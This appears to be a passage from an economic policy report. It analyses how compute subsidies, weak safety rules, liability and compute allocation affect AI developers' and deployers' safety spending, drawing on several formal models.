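X_p and X_s are the amounts of computing a developer uses for performance and safety, and p is its performance. s is the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster, so s = 9 means odds of 9 to 1, or a 90% chance. The constants A and B measure how productive the developer is. The exponents α and β determine how quickly safety and performance grow with computing. If an exponent is 0.5, the developer needs four times as much computing to double the corresponding quantity. θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises.

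Jensen and colleagues find that when developers are identical, cheaper computing lowers safety exactly when θ exceeds α/β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the threshold is 1, and every developer doubles its computing for both performance and safety. The odds of no disaster are then multiplied by 2^(α − θβ). If θ is 1.5, this factor is about 0.84, because the extra safety work doesn't fully offset the harm from the extra performance. If θ is 0.5, the factor is about 1.19 and everyone is safer.

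However, developers would not keep the same split. The last row of the table shows the model's solution for two identical developers when the price of computing halves and a disaster causes each of them a loss equal to half the value of the prize. The percentages are the chance that neither developer causes a disaster.

| | Odds when θ = 0.5 | Odds when θ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 9.0 (81%) | 9.0 (81%) |
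| Both developers double both kinds of computing | 10.7 (84%) | 7.6 (78%) |
| The price halves and developers choose a new split | 10.1 (83%) | 8.4 (80%) |

When cheap computing makes the race more dangerous, a developer has more to gain from safety work and shifts some computing towards it. This shift reduces the effect but does not reverse it.

An actual subsidy reversal would change the price of computing by much less than half. If every American state repealed its data centre exemption and computing became 4% more expensive, developers with fixed budgets would buy about 4% less. With the numbers above, that would raise the odds by about 1% if θ is 1.5 and lower them by about 1% if θ is 0.5.

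Nobody has measured θ for advanced AI. Jensen and colleagues think a strong trade-off between safety and performance is probably more likely. But they also cite research that points the other way, in which training for harmlessness improved with model size about as well as training for helpfulness did. The trade-off may also be weak for products such as self-driving cars, which few people would buy if they were unsafe.

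#### Subsidies for a single developer

A subsidy for one developer can lower safety when it is small and raise it when it is very large. With a small subsidy, the developer uses its cheaper computing to race harder, much as identical developers do when θ is high. With a very large one, its rivals can barely compete, so the developer can win while putting less into performance and has plenty of cheap computing left for safety. As its price of computing falls towards zero, the chance of avoiding a disaster approaches 100%.

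Withdrawing a small subsidy could therefore make the race safer, while withdrawing a very large one would bring back the rivals and the pressure to cut corners. Reducing a very large subsidy to a modest one might be worse than keeping or ending it, because a modest subsidy can make the race less safe. The model has only one round, so it can't show how quickly rivals would return. A developer that had used the subsidy to build a long lead might stay ahead for some time.

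The very large subsidy also works only because the prize has a fixed size. If a more capable model is worth more to its developer even without competition, the developer has a reason to keep improving performance after its rivals have given up.

Supporting the more careful developer can also increase the danger. If it is only somewhat more careful than its competitor, a subsidy can push the competitor to neglect safety to keep up. Jensen and colleagues find that supporting the more careful developer is reliably better only if the winner alone can cause a disaster and the competitor thinks safety is very easy to achieve. A government that withdrew support from a slightly more careful developer could therefore reduce the danger by accident.

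Jensen and colleagues checked these results numerically for many combinations of values but did not prove them. In their model, developers can't enter or leave the race. Computing is the only input, so the model doesn't cover cases where a developer has enough money for safety work but too few people to do it.

### Deployers who compete for customers

Tsoy models everyday errors, such as a chatbot's bad legal advice, but not catastrophes. In the model, one developer supplies several competing deployers, who bear the cost of the errors. The developer first decides how much safety training to do. Each deployer then bargains with the developer over a fee and decides how much more safety training to do. Finally, the deployers compete for customers.

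Both sides train the AI model on additional data, and each further piece of data prevents fewer errors than the last. Each deployer therefore aims for a certain total. If doubling the data halves the remaining cost of errors, the target is:

Target = √(b × A / λ)

Here b is the cost of errors per unit sold when the model has had only basic safety training, and λ is the cost of collecting one more piece of data. A measures how much profit the deployer loses when its cost per unit rises, and is unrelated to the A in the race model. The deployer does whatever work the developer has left undone to reach the target, and adds nothing if the developer has already passed it.

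Competition raises each deployer's target for safety data because a deployer with fewer errors has lower costs and can win customers from the others. With five deployers and moderately similar products (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), each aims for about 53% more safety data than would maximise the industry's total profit. This is still about 3% less than the level that is best for the firms and their customers together, even before counting any harm that errors do to customers.

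The developer, by contrast, may invest too little. Its safety work helps every deployer, but the developer receives only part of that value through bargaining. The deployers as a group would gain by paying it to do more, but each negotiates alone.

#### What subsidies do in this market

In Tsoy's model, the effect of a safety subsidy depends on which firms receive it. If the government pays 20% of deployers' costs for safety data, λ falls by 20% and the target rises by about 12%.

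A subsidy for the developer's safety work may not increase total safety work. As long as deployers are adding their own work to reach a target, they do less when the developer does more. If the subsidy ended, they would make up the difference, so the cost would shift to them but the product would be no less safe. The subsidy raises the total only if it takes the developer's work beyond the deployers' target, and in that case ending it would make the product less safe.

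Tsoy does not analyse subsidies for adopting AI, but the formula suggests that a fixed sum of money would not change the target of a firm that uses AI anyway, because the sum does not appear in the formula. Singapore's enhanced deduction acts as a fixed sum for a firm whose AI subscriptions already use up the S$50,000 limit.

A subsidy for each unit of use would raise the target, because deployers would sell more, so errors would cost them more in total. Suppose each unit costs a deployer half the highest price any customer would pay, and the government covers a tenth of that cost. The target then rises by about 5% and falls back when the subsidy ends. Paying a tenth of the cost of safety data instead would have about the same effect for much less public money, since safety is only part of what each unit costs.

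These results assume that deployers are identical and that AI changes their costs only slightly. The model therefore suits a travel agency that adds a chatbot better than a firm whose whole product depends on AI. It is also of little use for studying a subsidy reversal that makes many deployers abandon AI at once.

### How a weak rule can lower safety

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* does not include a subsidy, but it shows how a requirement on deployers can reduce a developer's effort. A government first sets a minimum level of safety for the developer, the deployer or both. The two firms then agree how to share their revenue. The developer builds the AI model to some level of safety, and the deployer improves it further before selling it.

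In the simplest case, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each firm's cost is the square of the amount of safety it adds. The table shows what happens if the firms share the revenue equally.

| Minimum level of safety | Developer's model | Final product | Developer's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.49 for the deployer | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
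| 0.50 for the developer, 1.00 for the deployer | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without a rule, the deployer adds 0.25 to whatever level of safety it receives from the developer, so if the developer does less, the final product is less safe and the developer earns less. If a rule requires the product to reach 0.49, the deployer has to reach that level even if the developer does nothing. By doing nothing, the developer saves the whole cost of its safety work and loses only 0.005 in revenue. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari also let the firms bargain over the shares in a version of this example, and the final product's safety again falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

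The drop in safety can be larger. With equal shares, a minimum of 0.38 would also lead the developer to stop its safety work, and the product would be almost a quarter less safe than with no rule. A minimum below 0.375 would change nothing, because the developer would lose too much revenue by stopping that work.

Rules that apply to both firms avoid the problem and can raise profits for both, as in the last row. Each firm would be willing to do more if it were sure the other would too, and the rules provide that assurance.

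#### Why Tsoy finds no such effect

In Tsoy's model, a rule that sets a minimum below the deployers' target changes nothing, because a deployer already fills any gap up to its target. The developer therefore gains no new opportunity to leave the work to others.

The disagreement comes mainly from how the models treat the cost of safety work. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the first small safety improvement is always cheap, however safe the AI model already is, so the deployer adds as much safety to a safer AI model as to a less safe one. Tsoy's deployer pays the same for every piece of data but gains less from each additional one, so it stops at the same total amount of data wherever it starts. Tsoy also attributes the disagreement to the lack of competition between deployers in Laufer and colleagues' model.

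Both kinds of deployer probably exist. A bank that won't launch a chatbot until its errors fall below a set number behaves like Tsoy's deployer. A small firm that spends two days testing any AI system it buys is closer to Laufer and colleagues' deployer, and a weak rule would be riskier in that case.

This matters for subsidies because a safety condition can act as a weak rule. If a government pays deployers only when their product passes an easy test, developers may leave more of the safety work to deployers. Ending the subsidy could then restore some of the developers' effort. But this would happen only if subsidised deployers made up a large share of a developer's customers, which is unlikely for a scheme in one small country. Testing the developer's own product too, before approving it for the subsidy, would reduce the risk.

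### Adding the threat of withdrawal

None of the three models includes a subsidy that the government may withdraw. Jensen and colleagues fix the price of computing for a single round, the subsidy in Tsoy's model lasts for the whole game, and the model by Laufer and colleagues has no subsidy. What follows is therefore inference from the models.

The threat of withdrawal matters most for a deployer that would stop using AI without support. In the earlier illustration, a 25% yearly chance of withdrawal cut the value of two years of benefits by 34% and of five years by 52%. If b in Tsoy's formula falls by these percentages, because the deployer expects to avoid fewer errors, the target falls by 19% and 31%. The target falls by less than b because the first pieces of data prevent the most errors and remain worth buying.

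The developer's own safety work usually depends little on one government's subsidy, so it limits how far safety falls when that subsidy ends. A deployer that would no longer pay for extra data still gets the safety work the developer put into the AI model.

The outlook is worse in the partnership model, because both firms depend on the same revenue. If they expect to earn 25% less from the product, each adds 25% less safety, and the final level falls from 0.50 to 0.375. The model would apply to a developer that builds a specialised AI model for one group of subsidised customers, such as clinics in a single country.

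In a race between developers, a very large subsidy for one of them improves safety only because its rivals give up. If the rivals expect the government to withdraw the subsidy in two years, they may keep racing, in which case the government would pay for the subsidy without making the race safer.

The threat could have the opposite effect when the subsidy is for safety work itself, since a firm can collect test cases early and keep using them. Choi and colleagues describe a firm that receives an old subsidy until it expires, while the government decides on its replacement. The old subsidy more than covers the cost of tying up the firm's capital, so the firm gives up money by waiting. A deployer would similarly gain by ordering tests before a safety grant closed. Safety spending would then rise before the deadline and fall after it, as with American wind farms. The early tests might suit the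 next AI system less well, though.

### Other reasons to spend on safety

Subsidies are only one influence on safety spending, and probably a small one for the largest developers. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's filing to go public, Mowshowitz (2026) puts its money on hand at $131 billion. Losing a state tax exemption would not force Anthropic to cut its safety research.

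#### Lawsuits

Lawsuits and fines raise the cost of errors, which is b in Tsoy's formula. If they double b, a deployer's target rises by about 41%, compared with 12% for a subsidy that pays a fifth of the cost of safety data. These penalties also need no public budget, so a firm that loses a subsidy still has this reason to be careful. But they lower firms' profits, which may lead some to avoid AI altogether.

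Tsoy finds that moving part of the existing legal liability from deployers to the developer changes neither side's safety work, because the developer raises its fees to cover the cost. Adding new liability increases safety work if firms can prevent most of the errors, but otherwise it mainly makes AI less profitable and can reduce safety work. These results, like the rest of the model, cover everyday errors. They may not hold for catastrophes, because a company that caused one might be unable to pay for the harm.

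#### Customers and investors

Businesses that ask AI suppliers for evidence of testing have reason to keep asking after a subsidy ends. But competition for customers can also work against safety, as in the race model, when customers notice better performance more easily than fewer errors.

Investors now have more information about the risks. Anthropic warns in its filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, and ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) describes the length of the warnings. The warnings give the company more reason to show that it is managing the danger, but they don't commit it to any spending on safety. Mowshowitz thinks the filing understates both the danger and the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety.

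#### Release standards and the division of computing

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to several layers of safety controls and audits. Gan (2026) points out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that the accord sets no penalties and no limit on how fast they develop AI. The audits could therefore raise safety spending without slowing development.

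Gan's model suggests how much that omission could matter. In one scenario, three racing developers face a 75% chance of catastrophe. Requiring each to devote 25% of its computing to safety, instead of 5%, lowers this to about 54%. A common limit on computing for capability research (making models more powerful) lowers it to about 4%. These figures depend on assumptions from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and are not estimates of the actual risk. If their proportions are roughly right, even a generous subsidy for safety computing would achieve much less than an agreement to limit computing for capability research.

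One developer can do little about this alone. In Gan's model, when one developer slows down, its rivals slow down by less. This may help explain why Anthropic, according to Mowshowitz, will accept outside evaluators inside the company whatever its rivals do, but wants other limits to apply to the whole industry.

How a developer divides its computing can affect safety research far more than a subsidy that makes computing slightly cheaper. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) starts with a split of 50% for capability research, 45% for customers and 5% for safety. If the shares stayed the same, a subsidy that let the developer buy 4% more computing would increase each amount by 4%. Moving five percentage points from capability research to safety would double the computing for safety. In 2023, OpenAI pledged more than that, promising 20% of the computing it had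 secured to research on controlling superintelligent AI.

Using more computing for safety also leaves less for either customers or capability research. Taking it from capability research usually does less harm when that research already uses a large share. Gan cites one leading developer's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of spending on computing went to purposes other than serving paying customers. On those figures, taking the extra computing from capability research would hurt customers less than taking it from the computing that serves them.
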